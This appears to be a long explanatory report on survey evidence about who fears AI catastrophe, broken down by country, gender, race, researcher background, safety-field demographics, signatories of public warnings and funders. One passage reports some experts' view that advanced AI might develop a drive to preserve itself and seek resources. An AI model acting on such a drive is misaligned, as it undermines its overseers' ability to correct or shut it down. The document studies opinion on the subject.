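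Together, these problems could change The Elders' 60% considerably. In the following example, everything except the 60% is made up. Suppose that in one poorer country, 60% of those surveyed saw a significant threat, 25% didn't and 15% weren't sure. Suppose the sample covered only the two-thirds of adults who are easiest to reach, and that in the remaining third, 25% see a threat, 15% don't and 60% aren't sure. Finally, suppose that one adult in ten has no opinion but agreed anyway.

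| How the result is calculated | Significant threat | Not a significant threat | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people the poll reached | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| All adults | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| All adults with an answer other than "not sure" | 69% | 31% | – |
| All adults, counting those who agreed without an opinion as not sure | 38% | 22% | 40% |

Depending on the pollster's choices, the news could report that either 69% or 38% of people in the same country see a significant threat from AI. Two pollsters who made different choices in two countries could easily report a 20-point difference between populations with identical views.

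Translation adds to the uncertainty. "Existential risk" is an academic term that even many English speakers don't know. A literal Chinese version, 存在风险, would usually mean just "there is a risk", so a careful translator has to refer to human survival instead. Corvino and Li couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally and used a phrase meaning "frontier AI". Differences in English wording alone changed the American results a good deal, so translators could unintentionally create or hide a gap between countries. To check for this, researchers usually have someone else translate the question back into English, which catches changes in meaning but not always in tone.

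### What the missing questions mean for the claim

Corvino and Li mention observers who regard Western "AI doomerism" as a preoccupation of rich countries, and perhaps an attempt to hold back technology in the Global South. The first claim is about public opinion and remains largely untested. Only the student survey and Anthropic's interviews clearly suggest less fear of extinction outside the West, and neither sampled any country's general population. The Elders' poll suggests that worry about AI is widespread in four large countries of the Global South, but the worry may have little to do with extinction.

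Advocates also lack good grounds for saying that people everywhere share their fear. They can fairly say that many Chinese researchers and students have thought about losing control of AI, since Zeng and Sun's respondents described it in their own words. But although about half of the people in the four countries see a "significant threat", that doesn't mean half of them expect, or even fear, the end of humanity.

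A good test would be fairly cheap, because Pew and Gallup already interview large random samples in poorer countries. If Pew added YouGov's extinction question to its annual survey, about 1,000 people per country would be enough to detect a gap of roughly six points between two countries, even with a design effect like the Annenberg survey's. The gap between the Chinese students and the American public was 38 points, so one round of interviews would be enough to detect a gap anywhere near that size between whole populations.

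## Surveys of AI researchers by gender, origin and region

AI researchers are less likely than the public to worry about AI catastrophe, or dismiss it, because they know little about AI. Most of them are also men, so surveys of researchers can show whether concern within the field comes mainly from its dominant group. The evidence on gender suggests that it doesn't. The evidence on region is thinner, and the main surveys don't compare white researchers with others.

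### Women and minorities in a 2022 survey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence. It surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. One of about 30 statements said it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Among people who took a side, 36% agreed overall, but agreement was higher among women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in the field (53%).

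The results come from 327 researchers who had published at least two recent papers, about 5% of those eligible. Only about 80 were women, and about 85 called themselves members of a minority. If those who gave no clear answer about their gender or minority status were typical, the overall figure implies that roughly 32% of men and 29% of non-minority respondents agreed. The gender gap would then be about 14 points, with a margin of error of about 12. The minority gap would be about 24 points with a similar margin, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as a minority, and some women may have counted themselves as one, so the 53% is not a figure for race and the two results are not fully independent.

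The statement also covers much more than AI taking control from humans. Someone could agree with it because an AI military warning system might mistake a harmless signal for an attack and start a nuclear war, which would not require superintelligence. The word "plausible" also sets a low bar for agreement. But some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than nuclear war, and others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose how to train and use them.

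Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minorities are more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately. The survey didn't test this explanation, which is close to the vulnerability account of the white male effect. The women's greater worry probably didn't come from a higher opinion of what AI could do, since only 37% of women, compared with 58% of men, thought that a model trained purely on text could ever understand language in a meaningful sense. People can doubt AI's abilities and still worry about disaster, because even a fairly stupid system can cause one if people trust it with weapons.

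### Male and female experts in the United States

A larger survey found a gender gap in general attitudes to AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States, collected between August and October 2024. To find the experts, the Pew Research Center listed authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, 12% of whom completed the survey.

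| | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| Expect a negative effect on the US | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |

The experts were far more positive than the public, but their gender gap was wider. Male experts were 27 points more likely than female experts to expect a positive effect, compared with 10 points among the public. About 750 of the experts were men and 210 were women, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points. All four gaps among the experts are larger than that.

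The gender gap among these experts is further evidence that unfamiliarity doesn't explain why women are warier of AI. All of the experts worked on AI or related topics, and 98% had used a chatbot. The gap resembles the older finding that female physical scientists rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did.

Part of the gap may still come from differences in what male and female experts study, if women more often study the social effects of AI. Pew's list included conferences on ethics and fairness as well as technical ones. Comparing men and women in the same specialty would show how much of the gap specialty explains. The questions in the table also aren't about catastrophe, so a female expert who is mainly concerned about AI may be thinking of biased hiring software, for example.

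The survey can't show whether white men stand apart from everyone else in the field. Half the experts were Asian, 32% were white, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black. Pew therefore had too few Black and Hispanic experts to analyse separately. It did have roughly 320 white and 510 Asian experts, enough to compare those two groups, but it didn't publish the comparison. Although Pew didn't design the survey to measure the make-up of the field, the figures are a warning against assuming that "AI researcher" means "white man", even in the United States. (AI safety researchers are a much smaller group and may have a different make-up.)

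Experts thought AI designers take some groups' views into account better than others'. Three-quarters said designers take men's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, while 44% said this about women's. About three-quarters said it about white adults, half about Asian adults and fewer about Black or Hispanic adults. The public ranked the groups similarly, though about four in ten or more were unsure.

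These answers support the critics' broader complaint that a narrow group shapes AI, but they don't show that this group fears AI the most. One Black expert told Pew that the people investing in AI and excited by it were mainly men, both white and non-white. That is one person's impression, but it matches the table, where men are more enthusiastic, and is close to O'Neil's picture of the typical rich white futurist.

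### Extinction estimates by region

The best-known figures on extinction come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it surveyed people who had published the previous year in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, 15% of those AI Impacts reached. Each researcher received a random selection of the questions, including one of three about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

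| What researchers estimated | Median | Mean | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16% | 1,321 |
| Chance that they cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 655 |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19% | 661 |

The last estimate should be no higher than the first, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, but they were assigned at random, so the researchers seem to have fallen for the conjunction fallacy, as YouGov's respondents did, even though they work with probabilities every day.

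Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave extinction a median chance of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of extinction were a Western preoccupation within the field. But the difference may not mean much, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a fairly small shift in opinion can then move a median from 5% to 10%.

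A separate question asked about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task. The median answer in every region was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Researchers educated in Asia gave a higher chance of an extremely good outcome (15%, compared with 10% for North America) and a lower chance of a moderately bad one (10%, compared with 15%). Overall, they were somewhat more hopeful about AI but no less worried about extinction.

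Researchers educated in Asia also expected such machines about 11 years sooner than other researchers did. This difference is more reliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in a journal in October 2025, reports that researchers educated in Asia expected these machines significantly sooner than those educated in North America in all three of the team's surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. An earlier arrival could make extinction seem more likely, because it leaves less time to prepare.

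But where researchers took their first degree is a poor guide to where they live now. Many who studied in Beijing or Delhi work in California, where they hear the same arguments as their American colleagues. The results therefore can't show what researchers living in Asia think.

The published comparisons of extinction estimates don't cover gender. Academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5% for extinction. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little, though worry may have led them to think about it. One table in the 2024 version of the paper suggests a much larger difference, with 71% of those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But another table shows a median of 5% for the same group, and the two figures can't both be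 right.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

In January 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and several researchers objected. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that many of the survey's questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He particularly disliked having to assume that someone would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

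Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that promote effective altruism. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, replied that this criticism was "probably hard to head off". But she said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied. She also said that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, and that concerns about AI "all add together as an emphasis to be careful".

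Dietterich's objection to the assumption applies to the question about long-run effects but not to the three extinction questions, which asked about future AI without assuming any particular level of ability. The medians for those three questions were no lower. The survey also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, 73% for rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality.

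The broader complaint, that framing affects the answers, is harder to address. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but the 5% is best read as a sign that many of them take the possibility seriously, not as a measurement of the danger. The comparison between regions is more reliable because everyone answered questions with the same framing.

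Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the choice of conferences. The survey left out the main ones on AI ethics, whose participants might well have given lower estimates. To avoid attracting mainly worried people, AI Impacts described the survey only vaguely in its invitations and offered every participant $50. The journal paper reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but that doesn't rule out that sceptics within each group were less likely to take part. Dietterich, one such sceptic, dropped out after seeing the questions.

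### What one thing worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed researchers who had written AI papers in a large online archive and asked, without suggesting any answers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 completed surveys from people in 92 countries, 3,718 of whom answered this question. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

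| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

The 3.4% is a little too narrow as a measure of concern about AI catastrophe, because someone who feared that humans would lose control of AI might have been counted under "alignment and control" or "disempowerment" instead. The three categories add up to 8.4%, but the true share is lower if some answers fell into more than one of them or referred to small failures of control. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than about existential risk itself. A few of those who named malicious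 use may also have been thinking of engineered plagues.

Hardly any of the researchers who took part put extinction first, and even 8.4% would be a small minority. Of the participants, 81% were men and 71% had doctorates, which suggests that being male, highly educated and close to the technology is not enough to make people put extinction first.

Bias scored only slightly higher, at 4.5%. O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to AI safety's attention to long-term dangers, but by the same measure researchers don't prioritise the harms that Crawford and Gebru emphasise either. The most common worries were about people using AI badly or for bad purposes.

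Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%), but the paper reports no gender difference for existential risk. Roughly 670 women and 3,000 men answered, so a gap of more than about 1.5 points would probably have shown up, and men probably weren't much more likely than women to name existential risk. The bias result also suggests that part of the greater concern among female experts in Pew's survey may be about discrimination, which would make Pew's gender gap weak evidence of who fears catastrophe.

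Academics and people in industry were about equally likely to name existential risk as a worry, according to Karanam. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of other researchers. The UCL team reports no difference this large between demographic groups in how often they named this worry.

The team didn't test for differences between regions. The survey had 714 respondents from low- and middle-income countries, 60% of them in China or India. If 3.4% of the 714 named existential risk, that would be about 24 people, too few to detect anything but a very large difference from the other respondents. The survey was also only in English.

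### How both results can be true

The first survey asked how likely a disaster is, and between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something as bad. The second asked researchers for their main worry, and only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10%, expect it to be decades away if it happens at all, and worry more about the fake videos already circulating.

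Suppose that both groups of researchers held the same views, that 45% of them gave extinction at least a 10% chance, and that everyone who named existential risk came from that 45%. Then only about one in 13 of those who saw a substantial chance of extinction would have named it as their main worry:

3.4% ÷ 45% ≈ 7.6%

That rate is low, but it is close to the one in The Argument's poll, where about 7% of voters who expected extinction put AI among their top two issues. Rethink Priorities found that people in Britain also seldom name AI unprompted, even as a cause of extinction.

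In the UCL survey, only 3.8% of researchers named inequality as their main worry, but when asked directly, a large majority agreed that they worried about AI harming some people more than others. Many researchers could likewise worry about extinction even if few name it as their main worry.

Some of the difference may still be real. The archive the UCL team used includes papers by social scientists and by people who apply AI in other sciences, and these researchers may think less about superintelligence than people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Only 7.6% of those invited responded, so this survey too could have missed people with particular views. Both surveys were done well before the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed researchers' opinions as well as the public's.

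### Disagreement between experts

Researchers' ideas about what AI is may explain some of the disagreement that gender, sector and region do not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself.

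The two sides disagreed less about what researchers should do. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% held both views. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with AI safety research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation and resources, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The sample also included a few AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship Field took part in. They know the vocabulary and are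 very worried, so they could have produced much of the correlation. People may also learn the vocabulary because they are worried.

In a small experiment within the survey, participants read one of four short passages and rated the same statements before and after. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. Reading one short text is a weak substitute for knowing a field, and only 87 people reached this stage, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. But one passage was a leading AI researcher's summary of the basic argument, which should have persuaded more sceptics if that argument was all they lacked.

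## Who works on AI safety and who signs the warnings

Women who work in AI seem to be at least as worried about catastrophe as their male colleagues, yet most AI safety researchers are men. Published counts support the claim about advocates for gender and, with some qualifications, for country. The evidence on race is weaker because the counts mostly cover the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with AI safety but also includes many people who work on poverty or animal welfare. The people who sign public warnings seem more varied than the researchers, though nobody appears to have counted them properly.

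### Men and women

The most direct count of AI safety researchers comes from AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the company's survey of about 125 technical alignment researchers. Men made up 84% of respondents and outnumbered women by about nine to one. If both figures are right, around 7% of respondents gave another answer or none.

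Some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, so the survey reached professionals as well as hobbyists. But Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of them with a post on LessWrong, a web forum whose users are mostly men. Nobody knows how many researchers saw the post and ignored it, so the survey has no response rate. It also included only about 12 women, and chance could shift their share by about five percentage points.

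MATS, a fellowship that trains about 120 AI safety researchers at a time, attracts a less lopsided mix of men and women. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four recent rounds of applications. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, and the analysis includes the 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people who completed an application and gave their gender. Mentors judged 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women good enough to take on. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to three points, so this 1.3-point gap is little evidence that mentors rate men and women differently.

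Across all four rounds, 8.2% of male applicants and 7.8% of female applicants passed, although MATS had to estimate who passed in two of the earlier rounds. Selection therefore doesn't seem to explain why there are fewer women than men. The main reason is that fewer women apply, though their share of applicants rose from 25% to 32% over the four rounds.

The next table compares these groups with the wider AI field, from which most technical safety researchers come. It also includes a 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement with 2,078 respondents. To make the figures comparable, the table leaves out people who gave their gender as neither man nor woman.

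| Group | Share who are women |
|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers, UCL survey, 2024 | 18% |
| AI experts in the United States, Pew, 2024 | 22% |
| NLP researchers, Michael and colleagues, 2022 | about 25% |
| Technical alignment researchers, Berg and colleagues, 2024 | about 10% |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 28% |
| Applicants to MATS, summer 2026 | 32% |
| Applicants who passed, summer 2026 | 28% |

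About 10% of alignment researchers are women, 40 points below women's share of the general population. Recruiting from a field where about 20% are women would account for 30 of those points, or three-quarters of the gap. That fraction would be about four-fifths using the lowest figure for women's share of the field, and about five-eighths using the highest.

The rest of the imbalance may be specific to alignment research, or it may reflect who reads LessWrong. Women make up a larger share of MATS applicants and of effective altruists than of the AI field. But MATS also recruits for policy and governance, which have attracted relatively more women than the most technical topics, so the share of women in technical research could be much lower than MATS's overall figure.

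Among NLP researchers, 46% of women and roughly 32% of men are worried, so greater worry among men probably doesn't explain the male majority in alignment research. In a field with four men for every woman, those rates would produce about 2.8 worried men for every worried woman. For alignment research to have nine men for every woman, worried men would have to join it at more than three times the rate of worried women. This calculation combines two small surveys, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the difference in joining rates is probably real.

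Personality may partly explain why some worried people join the field and others don't. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. They suggest that this sensitivity may draw people to AI safety. But women usually score higher than men on neuroticism, so if it were the only factor, we would expect more women in the field.

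Ideas about who is qualified may matter more. The men and women in the survey differed on whether alignment research requires an engineering background. An employer who thinks it does will be choosing from a mostly male pool. Most respondents thought alignment should draw on more disciplines, and doing so would probably bring in more women.

### Race, education and politics

Gebru called effective altruism "an overwhelmingly white male group" in 2022. In the movement's 2024 survey, 75% of respondents were white and 69% were men, so between 44% and 69% were white men. If race and gender were unrelated among respondents, the share was about 52%. The movement's 2022 survey also gives an estimate of about 52%. "Overwhelmingly" is therefore too strong, though white men are clearly over-represented, even compared with the American population.

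The response rate is unknown here too, because nobody has a full list of effective altruists. The organisers suspect that less committed members are less likely to answer, so the figures may represent highly committed members better than the rest.

Unlike the gender imbalance, the racial imbalance doesn't come from the AI field. Half of the American AI experts in Pew's survey were Asian, compared with 10% of effective altruists. Geography explains some of the difference, since nearly half of the effective altruists surveyed lived in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, where most people are white. But if the movement recruited mainly from American AI research, it would have far more Asian members.

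None of this shows how white the AI safety workforce is, the part of the claim about advocates that most needs a proper count. Many safety researchers are not effective altruists, and those who come through computer science departments may have a racial mix closer to that in Pew's data. MATS also records applicants' race, but it warns that small groups and missing answers make the results hard to interpret.

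There is little direct evidence about how wealthy the researchers are. The effective altruism survey recorded respondents' universities but not their incomes. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the top 25 in the world, so the movement is privileged in its education. About 70% of the survey's respondents leaned left and fewer than 5% leaned right. In AE Studio's survey of roughly 125 alignment researchers, only four called themselves conservative. Highly educated professionals often lean left, so these politics don't rule out the idea that fear of AI catastrophe is a view of the powerful.

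The survey also tests the priority claim among people who have all met the same arguments. If being white or male makes people put AI first, it should do so among them too. About 35% of effective altruists called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. These rates are far higher than any found in the general population. The best predictor of members' priorities was how involved they were in the movement. Men wanted slightly more resources to go to long-term causes, which include AI, than others did, and race made no substantial difference. Perhaps the movement mainly attracts people who are open to such causes, whatever their background. A comparison among members would then miss any effect that race has on whether people join.

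### Countries

Nearly nine in ten of the effective altruists lived in North America, Europe or Australia, and about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries. Research papers give a broader picture. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses machine learning to identify papers about AI safety. The table uses ETO's counts of safety papers and of all AI papers from 2019 to 2024.

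| Country | Share of AI safety papers | Share of all AI papers | Safety papers per 1,000 AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 14% | 45 |
| Germany | 5% | 4% | 39 |
| Canada | 3% | 2% | 34 |
| Britain | 4% | 4% | 32 |
| France | 2% | 2% | 29 |
| Italy | 2% | 2% | 25 |
| Japan | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| China | 12% | 25% | 15 |
| India | 4% | 10% | 12 |

Relative to their total output on AI, researchers in Western countries write two or three times as many safety papers as researchers in China, India or Japan. The United States produces 14% of all AI research, which explains about two-thirds of its share of safety papers. China's share of safety papers, however, is only half its share of AI research.

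The gap seems to be closing. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety papers grew by 365% in China and 66% in the United States, while India's grew about sixteenfold from a low base. China already produces more safety papers than Britain, Germany and Canada combined.

These counts are only a rough guide to who fears catastrophe. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* says that it defines AI safety very broadly and that the model makes mistakes. The engineering company Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety papers, presumably because it works on things like driverless cars. The earlier report put the American share at 30% for 2018 to 2023, so the estimates can change a lot between editions. Many papers lack information about where their authors work. Papers published only in Chinese are missing from both counts, which would distort the comparison only if Chinese researchers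 were especially likely to write about safety in their own language.

By the same kind of measure, research on present harms is even more American. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined roughly 700 papers on bias in AI and found that 49% had an American first author, about 56% had at least one American author, and about 9% had at least one from China. The comparison is imprecise because the other collection is so much larger, with more than 50,000 papers. But if American dominance makes research on catastrophe suspect, it should make research on bias suspect too. In both fields, where authors live is a weak guide to whom their work would help. People in Kenya may benefit greatly from an American study of biased software, and they would also benefit from American research that prevented an AI catastrophe.

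### The people who sign public warnings

Three statements have attracted the most attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* compared extinction by AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

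Neither organisation seems to have published a count of signatories by gender, race or country. Guessing race from names would be unreliable, so the lists can't show what share of the signatories are white. But the best-known signatories come from a wider range of backgrounds than Crawford's "affluent white men" suggests.

The shortest statement, from May 2023, had the narrowest appeal, and its most prominent supporters were AI researchers and executives. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed. These signatories fit the critics' description fairly well, at least in wealth and influence.

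Many people from outside technology signed the 2025 statement. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, mentions economists, artists, evangelical Christian leaders and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The evangelicals included Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, also signed. A newsletter from the Future of Life Institute also lists Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; seven former members of Congress from both parties; and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist.

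The famous names on the list show that the warning can appeal to a Democratic official, a Trump ally and a Chinese scientist, but not how common such people are among the signatories. Organisers approach prominent people in advance and put a varied selection at the top, because variety makes a statement more persuasive. They also want names that readers will recognise, and famous people tend to be rich. The top of the list is therefore likely to exaggerate how diverse and wealthy the signatories are.

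Names further down the lists are less reliable because anyone can sign online. The first version of the pause letter's list included people who had not signed, among them Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who disagrees with the letter's argument. Even a fully checked list would cover only a tiny part of the worried public. The 2025 statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Even if all of them came from Americans, they would represent only about one in 2,800 of the American adults who are concerned about AI threatening human survival, going by Quinnipiac's poll.

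### Why people signed the pause letter

A signature is also weak evidence that someone fears extinction. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed 143 people, mainly the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and others connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions (a 26% response rate) and spoke to 21 signatories. The paper was coursework and its sample is small, but it is more informative than the list of signatories.

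Most of those who replied did not expect the kind of apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and hardly any expected the pause to happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", because he thought AI was too important to leave to the free market. He told Struckman and Kupiec that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with present dangers. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but expected it to have an impact. One anonymous signatory admitted they had not read the whole letter.

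They mainly wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, a professor in Vancouver, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, because any company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind.

They often described dangers that critics accuse such letters of ignoring, such as misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some of their worries were closer to catastrophe. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about countries using AI in war, and Benjamin Rosman, who works in South Africa, feared that criminals could use it to produce poisons capable of killing many people. Only a few shared the letter's focus on extinction. One of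 them, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

People who disagreed with much of the letter may have been especially keen to explain why they had signed, so these interviews could understate how many signatories feared extinction. All the interviewees were also early signatories, whom the institute had often invited personally. The roughly 50,000 people who had signed by May 2023 may have had different motives. But if many experts signed without fearing extinction, even a perfect count of signatories by gender and country would not show who fears it.

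The wording of the 2025 statement leaves the same uncertainty. Its introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security as well as extinction, so a bishop worried about human dignity, a trade unionist worried about jobs and a researcher worried about losing control of AI could all sign it. The May 2023 statement mentions only extinction and should be a better guide to who worries about that, though someone who puts the risk at just 1% could sign it because they think even that deserves attention.

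Researchers could learn much more by surveying a random sample of verified signatories about their background, income and reasons for signing. With about 600 replies, they could estimate the share of men to within four percentage points. If only a quarter of people replied, as happened to Struckman and Kupiec, they would need to contact about 2,400 signatories and check whether those who didn't reply differed from those who did.

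### Who pays for the research

The claim that advocates are wealthy is strongest for donors. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify nearly 56,000 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It found 2,328 papers about AI safety and searched them for funders' names. Authors credited Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, in 120 papers. The next most common philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

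Open Philanthropy has mainly given away money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their fortune has therefore supported about twelve times as many of these papers as the next philanthropic source. This broadly fits the critics' picture of a few rich donors, but it is only an indication of how concentrated the funding is, because the count measures credits instead of money and leaves out campaigns, reports and most training programmes.

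Most of the research doesn't seem to depend on those donors, however, since the 120 papers are about 5% of the total. Employees of AI companies wrote or co-wrote many others, including 107 with authors from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. These companies also depend on wealthy investors, though their commercial interests may differ from a philanthropist's aims.

Safety research is also growing fastest outside the established organisations. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder in the analysis, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The search misses some links, but probably not enough to reverse the trend.

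The other 804 papers don't show that the researchers who wrote them independently came to fear catastrophe. The largest category of safety research is interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, and another large one is adversarial robustness, which studies how to stop people from tricking the models. Someone can find either subject interesting or useful without worrying about extinction. The growth shows that the research no longer depends on the original donors, but it is much weaker evidence of why people do it.

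### Rich people who reject the fear

Wealthy technologists also fund and promote the opposite view. LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. He shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, but did not join them in signing the May 2023 statement. DW notes that he was then working for Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called doomsday predictions about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. The billionaire investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that AI would save the world, and called the idea that it would decide to kill everyone a category error.

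These examples don't show how common such opinions are among the rich, and nobody seems to have polled billionaires. But they make it hard to attribute fear of AI to wealth, since people who own a large share of a technology company also have reasons to play down the technology's dangers.

The critics can reasonably reply that donors can shape the agenda whatever the public or other rich people think. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported in 2023 that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and that four experts were concerned about how the pause letter had used their work. The institute put extinction on front pages around the world. Polls showing that women or poorer people share the fear would not answer the critics' complaint, because those people had no say in how Musk spent his money.

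Some evidence suggests that donors and ordinary members of effective altruism have different priorities. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who didn't work on alignment. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but wrongly expected other members to put AI risk first. That expectation was closer to the largest donors' spending than to members' own opinions. The movement's much larger survey that year partly contradicts this, because AI risk tied with global health for the highest rating. Donors have probably influenced what members think the movement stands for, but it is less clear that they have imposed a priority that members reject.

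It is also unclear whether the donors divert effort from present harms. The growth of safety research at the big conferences could be drawing researchers from work on fairness or from work on making AI more powerful. The classification of conference papers could help to settle this. Its data are public and include a separate category for ethics and fairness, so anyone could check whether that category shrank as safety research grew, and whether the change was greatest where the large donors were most active.
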